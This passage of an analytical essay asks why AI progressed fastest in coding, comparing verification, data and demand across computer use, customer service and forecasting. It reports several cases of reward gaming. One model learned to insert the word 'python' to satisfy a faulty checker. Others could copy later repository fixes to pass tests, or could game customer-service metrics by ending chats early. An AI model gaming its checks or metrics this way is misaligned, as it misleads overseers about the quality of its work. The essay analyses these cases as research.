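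The failures suggest that agents struggle here because they can't easily tell when they've made a mistake. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents now have little trouble clicking or typing, but they forget conditions, miss messages that arrive during the task, and guess when they should ask. They spend less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. Unlike a coding agent with tests to run, an agent filing an expense claim sees "Submitted" whether or not the amount is right. The benchmark's designers have a script that checks the amount, and so do developers during training, but the agent has no such check while it works. Greenblatt would expect agents to fall furthest behind on this kind of task.

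Computer use is evidence against the idea that a field needs abundant recordings of human work before AI can improve quickly. It is weaker evidence against the revenue explanation than mathematics is, because demand existed first and led companies to pay for training environments. Cheap verification came largely from that spending.

### Customer service

Customer service also had early buyers, and it had the data that computer use lacked, because companies have recorded their support chats and calls for decades. Those records were useful well before training with automatic checks (RLVR) became common. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in 2020 and 2021. The assistant, based on an early OpenAI model, was trained on the company's own transcripts to suggest replies like those of its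 best workers. Workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced improved by about 30%, while the most experienced became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

That is a measured improvement with hardly any automatic verification, which supports the data explanation. The data also limits the improvement, because a system that copies the best workers will bring others closer to their level but has no obvious way to surpass them.

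Some customer support work can be checked exactly. In *τ-bench* (2024), Yao and colleagues had one model play a customer who wanted, for example, to exchange a pair of shoes, while the model under test played the support worker. The worker had the shop's rules and could change its order database. A program then compared the final database with the correct one. GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half the tasks, and in the retail part it succeeded in all eight attempts at the same task less than a quarter of the time.

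Models then improved about as fast as they did at coding. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 96.7% on the telephone-support tasks in a later version of the benchmark. Two months earlier, no model had scored above 49% on them. GPT-5 also scored 81.1% on the retail tasks and 62.6% on the airline tasks. So progress in customer service no longer looked slow once researchers had turned part of the work into tasks a program could grade.

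The rest of the job is harder to check. Suppose a passenger misses a flight because of a funeral, and the rules allow no refund. A good worker might find an exception, offer a credit, or refuse kindly. No database holds the right answer, so companies rely on indirect measures such as how many chats end without a human, how long they take, and how customers rate them. A model could improve all of these measures without doing the job better, by making human staff hard to reach, ending conversations early, or giving refunds to everyone who complains.

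Klarna, a Swedish payments company, found that such measures can mislead. In early 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer chats, with satisfaction ratings as good as those of its staff and 25% fewer repeat enquiries. None of these figures showed a problem, but in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that the result was lower quality. The company began hiring people again.

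Customer service is a difficult case for the revenue explanation, because companies would save a lot of money if AI did the whole job well, and many have tried. It would be much better evidence if anyone could say how far customer service AI is behind coding AI. That is hard to measure because companies care most about whether the customer stays, which takes months to learn and depends on much besides the last chat.

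## Whether the credit can be divided into shares

Even if we measured exactly how far AI for customer service lags behind AI for coding, we couldn't work out from that alone what percentage of the gap is due to verification. We would also need to know how verification, data and demand combine, and to specify what "due to" means.

### An invented example

Suppose AI's progress in a baseline field scores 1. In coding, better verification multiplies progress by 4, more data by 3, and more demand by 2, so coding scores 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. The example leaves out developers' own use, which would add another multiplier without changing the argument.

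If coding had only the baseline field's verification, its score would fall from 24 to 6, a loss of 75%. It would lose 67% with only the baseline field's data, and 50% with only that field's demand. These losses add up to 192% because most of the score depends on more than one factor, and the sum counts that part more than once.

Epidemiologists have the same problem. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* points out that the shares of a disease attributed to different exposures can add up to more than 100%. So even if verification accounts for 75% of coding's score, the other causes could account for more than 25%. According to *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, some people have made this mistake with breast cancer, inferring that 75% of it is unexplained because the major risk factors are estimated to account for about 25%.

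The answer also changes if we start from the baseline field. Giving it coding's verification and nothing else raises its score from 1 to 4, which closes 13% of the 23-point gap between the two fields. Taking verification away from coding lowers coding's score by 18 points, or 78% of the gap. The 13% figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to build verifiers for a neglected field, while the 78% figure helps answer how good AI would be at coding without software tests.

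A method from game theory, the Shapley value, produces shares that do add up. It adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes:

| Order in which the factors arrive | Verification adds | Data adds | Demand adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, data, demand | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Verification, demand, data | 3 | 16 | 4 |
| Data, verification, demand | 9 | 2 | 12 |
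| Data, demand, verification | 18 | 2 | 3 |
| Demand, verification, data | 6 | 16 | 1 |
| Demand, data, verification | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| **Average** | **9.5** | **8** | **5.5** |

The Shapley value assigns verification 41% of the 23-point gain, data 35% and demand 24%, but these shares depend on a convention. Acting alone, the three factors would add only 3, 2 and 1 points. The other 17 points appear only when two or three factors are present together, and the Shapley value splits them equally among the factors involved. No experiment could show that an equal split is the true division of a cause, though it may be a fair way to divide money between business partners.

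If we measure progress in doublings, as METR does with time horizons, the order of the factors no longer affects their shares. A 24-fold gain is about 4.6 doublings, of which verification supplies 2, data 1.6 and demand 1. The shares add up this way only because the example assumes the factors multiply.

Suppose instead that the scarcest factor limits progress. Coding then scores 2, the smallest of its three numbers. Improving verification from 4 to 40 would not change the score, while raising demand from 2 to 3 would raise it to 3, so only demand matters at the margin. But losing any one of the three advantages would lower the score to 1, so the Shapley value gives each a third of the credit. A company that divided its budget by those shares would waste the two-thirds it spent on factors other than demand.

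### How real factors combine

Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each has laid. But if one man only makes mortar while his partner does all the bricklaying, measuring the mortar against the bricks can't tell us how much of the wall each man built. The article, first published in 1974, is about genes and environment, but training a model is also more like the second case, because a verifier is useless until a model can attempt the task, and every attempt costs money.

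Experiments have revealed some of the rules. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained a small model to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting the test results. They describe the quality of a verifier with one number:

J = 1 − (share of bad attempts that pass) − (share of good attempts that fail)

Perfect tests have a J of 1. Tests that pass 10% of bad attempts and fail 30% of good ones have a J of 0.6. In the simple form of reinforcement learning, which only subtracts the group's average score, the learning signal is proportional to J if the errors are random. A model should then need about 1.7 times as much training with these tests as with perfect ones. A company can make up for mediocre tests by spending more on training, so progress depends roughly on test quality multiplied by spending.

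When J is zero, the tests pass good and bad work equally often, so no amount of spending helps and verification becomes the bottleneck. In the experiments, accuracy rose with training when J was above zero and fell when it was below. With the amount of training fixed, the model scored between 14.6 and 16.0 at a J of 0.3, compared with 20.8 with accurate tests.

More spending can even do harm if the checker is flawed. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic problems in which the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The model reached 85.6% accuracy with a normal checker but ended at 0.6% with the faulty one, because training rewarded it for including the word. Whether extra money speeds up progress or collapse depends on the checker, so demand has no fixed effect that we could turn into a share.

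#### Earlier attempts to divide the credit

Researchers have used Shapley values on AI progress before. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) attributed 60–95% of the improvement in models' ability to predict text to more computing power and 5–40% to better algorithms. Much of that range comes from which models are compared. Algorithms get 41% of the credit for progress from a 2012 design to a 2016 one, but only 5% for progress from an early Transformer (the design behind today's language models) to GPT-2 a year later. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found algorithms and computing power about equally important.

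Later work questioned what such figures measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested several improvements to language models one at a time. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that training would become 21.7 times as efficient, but the measured figure for all the improvements together was 7.9. The paper also found that the Transformer's advantage over an older design grows with computing power. According to a post in Epoch AI's newsletter, the advantage rose from about 6 times to 26 times as computing power increased 30-fold. Dividing the credit between the design and the computing power is then arbitrary, because each made the other more valuable. The post also suggests that much of what earlier studies credited to algorithms came from better training data.

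These studies had figures for computing power, though these were often only estimates. Nobody has a comparable measure of how verifiable a field is, so a percentage for verification would be even less reliable.

Comparing fields doesn't avoid the problem. Lewontin points out that the share of a difference a cause explains depends on how much the cause varies within the group studied. Python and Fortran programs are equally easy to test, so verification explains none of the difference in how well models write them. Fixing a bug and redesigning the same program draw on the same public code, so data explains little of the difference in how well models do the two tasks. Both factors could still be important.

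### How the factors cause one another

In the invented example, verification, data and demand are separate advantages, but in programming each helped to create the others. Companies that sell software lose customers when an update breaks something, so their programmers were writing automated tests long before anyone trained a language model on them. Code is therefore easy to check partly because of demand for software, which is much older than demand for AI that writes it.

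When engineers turn a past bug fix into a task, as in SWE-bench, they get both the code that the model learns from and the tests that score its work from the same public repository. Whether we credit data or verification therefore depends mostly on how we classify the repository.

Public code can also weaken a verifier. Barber and Denain warn that if an engineer sets up a repository carelessly, the model can look up later versions of the project and copy the real fix. The tests will pass, but the model will have learned to search for answers.

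Revenue pays for training environments that supply new verifiers, and customers also provide data. Barber and Denain note that Cursor, which sells a coding tool, can build training tasks from records of how people use it. Better models then attract more customers, whose payments fund further improvements. A small head start can therefore grow into a large lead. If public code provided the head start, it could deserve a little of the credit or nearly all of it, depending on whether we also credit it with the improvements that later revenue paid for.

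### Total and direct effects

Economists and epidemiologists deal with tangled causes like these by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. For demand, the main paths are:

- demand → more computing time and staff → better models
- demand → new verifiers → better models
- demand → more data → better models

Better models also increase demand. We can avoid a circular explanation by dating the steps, so that sales in 2025 pay for verifiers in 2026, which improve the models that companies sell in 2027.

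Demand's total effect includes all three paths, while its direct effect, measured with verifiers and data held fixed, includes only the first. Suppose that doubling demand in a field speeds up progress by a factor of 1.2 through extra computing time and staff, and by a further factor of 1.5 because companies build verifiers. Ignoring data, progress becomes 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 times as fast. A researcher who compares only fields with equally good verifiers will find the factor of 1.2 and may conclude that demand hardly matters.

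This could easily happen with computer use, where demand came first and paid for most of the verifiers. Anyone who compared computer use only with fields that have equally good verifiers would credit the verifiers and overlook the demand that made them worth building. In the drug industry, by contrast, Acemoglu and Linn estimated the total effect of market size, including the effect of any new research methods that larger markets paid for.

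Comparing fields with equal verification creates another bias. If two fields have equally good verifiers but one has far fewer customers, that field probably got its verifiers for some other reason, such as being naturally easy to check, as formal proof is. The comparison is then between naturally easy fields with few customers and naturally hard fields with many, which can make demand look useless or even harmful.

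The total effect is the right one for predicting what happens when customers start paying for AI in a new field. A foundation that plans to build the verifiers itself should care more about the direct effect, because it wants to know how much customers would add once the verifiers exist.

### Questions that do have answers

There is no single answer to how much of the lead is due to verification, but we can calculate what would happen if verification became ten times cheaper while spending stayed fixed. The earlier budget of $44 million bought 10,000 coding tasks at $2,000 each, plus $2,400 each in computing time. Assuming the whole $2,000 is spent on making a task checkable, cutting that cost to $200 would let the same budget buy about 16,900 tasks, or 69% more.

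In a field where making a task checkable costs $20,000, the same budget covers about 1,960 tasks. If that cost falls to $2,000, the budget covers 10,000, about five times as many. Cheaper verification therefore increases the number of tasks much more in this field than in coding, where computing time is already the larger expense. The difference might be even larger if spending could change too, because companies might enter a field that had been too expensive.

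The arithmetic gives the number of tasks, but finding out how much the models would improve takes an experiment.

#### Equal training budgets

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of the same models on each of six fields, using 3,000 checkable examples per field. Mathematics, coding and science improved whichever field the model practised on. Logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting a program's output without running it improved much only when the model practised on that kind of task. Cheng and colleagues suspect that mathematics, coding and science did better because pretraining had covered them more thoroughly. If they are right, data still matters a lot when verification and the amount of practice are roughly equal.

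Equal numbers of examples can still differ in cost. In the last stage of filtering, the researchers discarded 89% of the science questions but only 24% of the coding problems. They were stricter with science partly because a model had to check the answers, which was less reliable than running code. A fair comparison of budgets would include the cost of the discarded questions.

The order of training also needs to be the same, because it can change the result. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model trained on science questions scored 38.3% on a science test. The score fell to 25.4% when the model was then trained on mathematics, but rose to 40.8% when the mathematics training came first. The Shapley value assumes that the total is the same whichever factor comes first, which isn't true here.

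Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, came closer to isolating verification. They fixed the training method and used 5,000 questions each time, varying only the kind of question and what scored the answers. The scorer was either a verifier that compared the final answer with a known correct one, or a reward model, which had learned from human preferences and never saw the correct answer. These are the results on a test of open-ended conversation:

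| Training questions | Scored by a verifier | Scored by a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 29.9 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | 35.1 | 47.8 |

From a baseline of mathematics with a verifier, changing only the scorer adds 4.4 points and changing only the questions adds 5.2. Changing both adds 17.9, so 8.3 of those points appear only when both are changed.

On mathematics and coding, the choice between a verifier and a reward model made surprisingly little difference. Training on ordinary chat requests with the reward model raised the score on a simple coding test from 58.5% to 82.3%, while training on mathematics with the verifier raised it to 82.9%. A small model evidently doesn't need an exact verifier to make quick gains on easy coding problems, though a verifier may matter more in long training on hard tasks. On the AIME mathematics contests, the hardest test in the study, the model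 scored 14.3% after training with the verifier and 11.7% after training with the reward model.

#### Withholding data

Researchers can't remove code from a model that has already learned from it, but they can train small models from scratch. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) did this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using generated arithmetic word problems with the same underlying structure but different settings, such as a zoo or a school. They pretrained the models on many problems in one setting and few or none in another, then trained all of them equally on both settings, with automatic scoring of their answers.

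Practice did not teach the models to handle the rare setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining material. When the setting made up 1%, practice worked even on the hardest problems, although the models had seen only the simplest ones in that setting. In a related experiment, practice added no new ability on problems that pretraining already covered well. More data therefore makes a verifier more useful up to a point and less useful after that, so no single multiplier describes what data contributes.

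#### Adding verifiers and customers

*Agnostics* added a verifier to neglected programming languages and found large improvements in some of them, but the model already had general programming ability to build on. A stronger test would be to build verifiers for a random half of 40 neglected kinds of office work and compare progress in the two halves a year later. Choosing at random matters because companies would otherwise start with the fields they expected to be easiest.

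The same experiment could measure demand if a funder promised to buy the resulting tools in a randomly chosen half of each group. Suppose the average improvements were:

| | No verifier supplied | Verifier supplied |
|---|---|---|
| **No promise to buy** | 4 points | 12 points |
| **Promise to buy** | 14 points | 17 points |

In fields where companies had to build their own verifiers, the promise would add 10 points, which is demand's total effect. In fields where they already had verifiers, it would add only 5, which is roughly the direct effect, provided the promise doesn't also bring in more data. Comparing only fields that already had verifiers would therefore miss half of demand's total effect.

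Companies train one model for many kinds of work, so practice on insurance claims might also improve its expense reports, which would make these results harder to interpret. An AI company could avoid this in the verifier half of the experiment by training separate copies of a smaller model, each on a single kind of work.

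## What each explanation predicts for forecasting tools

Forecasting is one of the few kinds of work for which nobody has to build a verifier, because we eventually learn whether an event happened. But the answer comes late, and a single answer reveals little about how good the forecast was. The four explanations for AI's lead in coding therefore differ on which questions AI should learn to forecast well.

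### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives an example from Iowa. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, who gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning. Polymarket put it at 43%. Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Turek won:

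- Superforecasters: (0.52 − 1)² = 0.23
- Polymarket: (0.43 − 1)² = 0.32

Forecasters can expect their best score under this rule when they report the probability they actually believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who answers 70% will average 0.21 over many such events, which is the best possible average, while one who answers 100% will average 0.30.

Luck still has a large effect on any single score. Suppose one forecaster answers 70% and another answers 60% on events that have a 70% chance of happening. The first forecaster's score is better by only 0.01 on average, and is worse the 30% of the time that the event doesn't happen. The average difference reaches twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck, only after about 340 unrelated events. By contrast, software tests can usually tell a working repair from a broken one in a single run.

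### How past questions leak their answers

Developers can't wait months for every score, so they train and test models on past events that happened after the model's training text ends. The model still has to forecast these events because the outcomes aren't in that text, and developers can score the forecasts immediately.

This works only if the answer stays hidden. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe many ways it can leak. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leaks through the material a model receives from leaks through its parameters. In the first case, for example, a news article dated May can include a correction from July, or a search engine may rank a page highly because of what happened later. Cleaning the questions can't fix leaks through the parameters, and telling a model to ignore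 what it knows doesn't help much. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore the answers and models that really didn't know them.

Even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. "Will this company go bankrupt before the end of 2026?" can resolve to Yes on any day, but to No only at the end of the year. If a researcher collects only questions of this kind that resolved by June, every answer will be Yes, and a model trained on them may learn to predict Yes for any question with that wording.

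Developers also need a constant supply of new forecasting questions, because a question about an election in July 2025 is useless for testing a model that learned from news published in 2026.

### Which questions should AI answer well?

If cheap verification matters most, AI should do best on questions that resolve clearly within weeks, because developers can collect thousands of them. It should do worse on conditional questions, such as whether unemployment would rise if a government increased a tax, because these resolve only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance of coming true, about four-fifths of the forecasts can never be scored, and getting the 340 scored events in the earlier example would take about 1,700 questions. AI should do worse still on questions about 2040, because their answers can't be used for training this decade. A forecasting agent also can't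 check its answer as it works, the way a coding agent can by running tests, though it can look for more evidence.

The revenue explanation predicts more progress on forecasts that people will pay for. A tool slightly more accurate than market prices can earn money without any customers, so AI should improve first on heavily traded questions about sports, elections and interest rates. Unlike the verification explanation, the revenue explanation also predicts progress on conditional questions, because a company choosing between two plans wants to know what would happen under each.

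Abundant data should help most on topics with a lot of news and many resolved questions. A study of forecasting platforms covered about a million resolved questions and contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). However, these records are less useful than a code repository because they mostly contain prices and outcomes, with little of the reasoning. All the main platforms also overrepresent American politics, and each has its own specialty, such as cryptocurrency on Polymarket and sports on Kalshi, another prediction market. AI should therefore be better at forecasting a US Senate race than a provincial election in a country with little online news. Traders prefer well-covered topics too, so this prediction is hard to distinguish from the one based on revenue.

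The own-use explanation predicts that forecasting tools will improve once AI companies rely on forecasts for their own planning, such as deciding which experiments to run or how much computing power to buy. Forecasts about AI should then improve first.

### Bots against professionals

The forecasting website Metaculus has compared AI forecasting programs, or bots, with ten professional forecasters, or Pros, whom it selects for their records. A typical bot searches for news, asks one or more language models for a probability and submits the result. For a question that resolves to Yes, the bot team's score is:

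score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

If the bots give the actual outcome a 60% probability and the Pros give it 66%, the bots score about −9.5. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and an average of −1.25 means about 1% less.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
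|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer result with a p-value of 0.935, and the interval is calculated from that value. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear 93.5% of the time. The teams could still differ in skill, since the interval includes a real lead of several points for either side.

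Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that 173 bots forecast on 297 questions in spring and that the Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only the other 198 questions, so it couldn't favour bots that had been lucky on the shared ones. It then took each team's median forecast on yes-or-no questions. The Pros had three days per question and could read one another's comments, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins.

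Individual Pros still outperform individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. A bot team's score also depends heavily on which bots are in it. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public, and an AI won for the first time (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville compares such contests to exhibition matches. He works with Preseen, a forecasting start-up whose system came third in the spring cup.

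#### ForecastBench and the market price

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reported results from the institute's own benchmark. Half of the benchmark's questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting platforms and more often call for judgment about one-off events. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, a system from the start-up Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions, though the difference could easily have been due to chance.

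The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to adjust for the difficulty of newer questions. It planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether 527 entries could beat that price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

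ForecastBench also runs its own simple models with and without the price:

| Forecast on market questions | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Always answer 50% | 50 |
| Simple models, without the price | 51.5 |
| Simple models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copy the price | 70.9 |

Without the market price, these models did little better than a coin toss. They also had no access to current news, so tools that search the web should do better. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the top systems may mostly be repackaging market prices, and notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. But the superforecasters saw prices too, and nobody has tested whether Cassi's system could forecast well without prices.

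Together, the contests show that AI teams now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. Matching the best people is easier in forecasting than in programming, because chance limits how far the best forecasters can get ahead. On events with a true 70% chance, for example, nobody can expect to average a Brier score better than 0.21.

### Training on what happened

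Training models on outcomes directly tests the verification explanation. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way. They collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, picked a random date while each was open, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model wrote out its reasoning and a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. They later added 100,000 automatically generated questions. The model saw each question only once, in order of date, because repeating old questions taught it the answers.

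GRPO, the algorithm that developers often use for coding, made the model badly overconfident. The model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% when the researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and a group has two attempts, one answering 90% and the other 100%. The 100% answer scores slightly better if the event happens and much worse if it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both differences the same weight, so training favors the 100% answer because it scores better nine times out of ten.

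| | Reward for 90% | Reward for 100% | Advantage of 100%, before dividing | Advantage of 100%, after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (90% of the time) | −0.01 | 0 | +0.005 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen (10% of the time) | −0.81 | −1 | −0.095 | −1 |
| Average | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.005 | +0.8 |

Before the division, the rare large penalty outweighs the frequent small gains, so training favours the honest 90% forecast. The division makes every win and loss count the same, which pushes the model towards false certainty. This matters much less in coding, where an attempt either passes or fails.

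Turtel and colleagues tested the model on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. They excluded questions whose selection might reveal the answer, and used another model to check the headlines for information from after the forecast date.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| Trained model, combining seven forecasts per question | 0.190 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 |

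Training and combining forecasts closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market. In simulated trading, with one small bet on every question, the trained model made $52 and o1 made $39. A model can be less accurate than the market overall and still make money if it often correctly predicts whether the price is too high or too low.

#### Turning the news into questions

Yes-or-no questions make poor training material because a model with bad reasoning is still right half the time by luck. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore used open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. One AI model wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles. Another discarded those that were unclear or had no definite answer, and rewrote passages that hinted at the answer. Further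 filtering left 52,183 questions, 7% of the original set. When the researchers left the hints in, training made the model being trained worse at forecasting.

The model had to give an answer and state its confidence. Rewarding it only for correct answers made its stated confidence unreliable. Rewarding it only with a Brier-style score made it explore less on hard questions, probably because it could avoid any penalty by giving any answer with 0% confidence. Combining the two rewards worked best. On events from May to August 2025, the 8-billion-parameter model was competitive with much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration (how closely stated confidence matches results, so that events rated 70% likely happen about 70% of the time). Its calibration also improved on tests unrelated to forecasting.

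This is fairly strong evidence that forecasting tools can be trained even though answers arrive late, since software can turn old news into tens of thousands of usable tasks. It also suggests that revenue and market data are less essential than they seem, because a news archive can supply questions nobody has ever bet on. But the archive has its own bias, since the training articles came from five English-language outlets.

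*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) avoids the wait for outcomes by using current market prices on 512 Polymarket questions as the correct answers. A price is available immediately and is less noisy than a single outcome, and small models trained this way beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a model rewarded for matching the market also learns to copy the market's mistakes. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains agents on a live stream of questions and lets them search for information during training. Waiting for real outcomes makes leakage much less of a problem but brings back the delay.

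### What caused the jump in 2026

The bot team's score improved by almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. Four plausible causes are better general models, better scaffolds, training on outcomes, and money from markets. A scaffold is the software around a model that makes it search, split up the question, make several forecasts and combine them.

Metaculus runs dozens of simple bots that use the same prompt with different models, which helps to separate the first two causes. It estimates that the best general models improve by about 0.9 points a month, and that in autumn 2025 the top five scaffolded bots scored 5 to 11 points more than a simple bot. At that rate, nine months of better models would add about 8 points. If good scaffolds added another 5 to 11, the total would be 13 to 19 points, enough to explain most or all of the jump. This is only a rough check,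 because the estimates come from a different score and the jump has a wide margin of error.

The two causes, better models and better scaffolds, also depend on each other. Early scaffolds added little, and in the second quarter of 2025 a simple bot running OpenAI's o3 came second out of 96. By spring 2026, the best simple bot came 18th out of 173. Metaculus thinks newer models are much better at using scaffolds, so part of the gain comes from the two together.

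General models may get some of their forecasting ability from training on mathematics and code. Training on checkable problems greatly improved extended reasoning, and more reasoning seems to improve forecasts. Eight pairs of spring bots differed in how much reasoning the model did, and in every pair the bot that reasoned more scored better. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 11.3 points with high reasoning effort and 4.6 at its standard setting. Training on mathematics and code may therefore have improved forecasting more than any forecasting data did.

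Training on outcomes probably contributed less. The ten highest-ranked bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring survey, excluding Metaculus, all used ordinary GPT-5 models in their final forecasts. Metaculus found that specially trained models had mostly failed to match the best general ones, though the start-up Mantic trained an open model to the level of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Mantic's model may be most useful when combined with other models, since it makes different mistakes.

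#### Forecasting for profit

Forecasting start-ups have begun to make money from trading. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) cites one founder's report that an AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another start-up, FutureSearch, reports beating the stock market by 25%. Live trading is a good verifier in one respect, because the AI can't have already seen tomorrow's prices. But people at a prediction-market conference are more likely to hear from traders who made money than from those who lost it.

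The order of events doesn't suggest that this income caused the jump. The start-ups mostly build on models from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and they could trade profitably only once those models were good. Seven of the ten best bots in Metaculus's spring tournament came from hobbyists, and Metaculus's *FutureEval* (2026) puts its prizes at $175,000 a year. By comparison, Anthropic alone had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments. Revenue from AI in general paid for most of the progress in forecasting, with very little coming from forecasting revenue.

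*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised forecasting tools. A year earlier, Metaculus had estimated that good scaffolding was worth about nine months of progress. So everything the specialists add, including scaffolds, special training and trading income, is worth perhaps six to nine months of progress. That lead is valuable to a trader but small compared with what general models have gained since 2024.

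The forecasting record doesn't fit a strict version of the verification explanation, in which each field needs its own fast verifier. AI caught up with the best human forecasters even though forecasting's verifier is slow and noisy. The record fits much better with a looser version, in which training on checkable work improves reasoning in every field.

### If one thing happens, what follows?

Conditional questions are the best test for distinguishing the verification explanation from the revenue explanation. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year ago, AI did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to think AI is still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions and expect it to improve gradually. The institute is working on a benchmark that should give a clearer answer within months.

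Demand has already led FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic to offer conditional forecasting products, as the revenue explanation predicts. So far, the verification explanation has also correctly predicted what works less well, but the data explanation predicts the same weakness, because prediction markets have rarely offered conditional questions. That is partly because they have to refund everyone when the condition doesn't come true.

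Causal questions are harder. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that a recession is more likely if the opposition wins the next election. That could be because a weakening economy would make the opposition win, but voters might conclude that the opposition would harm the economy. A tool could try to address this by forecasting every combination of the relevant circumstances and comparing cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but feasible for an AI. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

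Such a study is difficult because history happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to get around this. Researchers can load a saved game, change a single decision, and play on many times to see what difference it makes. This lets causal forecasters start again, as programmers have always been able to do. If AI learns to make good causal forecasts in Freeciv but not about real economies, the game will have the same weakness as driving simulators, whose simulated people may not behave like real ones.

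### Questions about 2040

Alexander paid FutureSearch $8 to estimate the chance that Americans will have half as many respiratory infections by 2040. After five minutes and 212 sources, it answered 7%. Preseen's system answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on how one reads the question. The agreement is reassuring, but all three may have made the same mistake. FutureSearch said that halving infections would be very hard without a dramatic acceleration from AI, and forecasters have trouble predicting that kind of change.

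Past questions are little help for testing 14-year forecasts, because researchers would need a model that had read nothing written after 2012, and it would have much less text to learn from than a modern one. A machine can still check whether a set of forecasts is consistent, without waiting for the outcomes. If a model gives a 20% chance of an event by 2035 and 15% by 2040, at least one number is wrong. Chandak and colleagues report that their training greatly improved consistency on long-term questions. This is a much weaker check than comparing forecasts with outcomes, because consistent forecasts can still be far from the truth.

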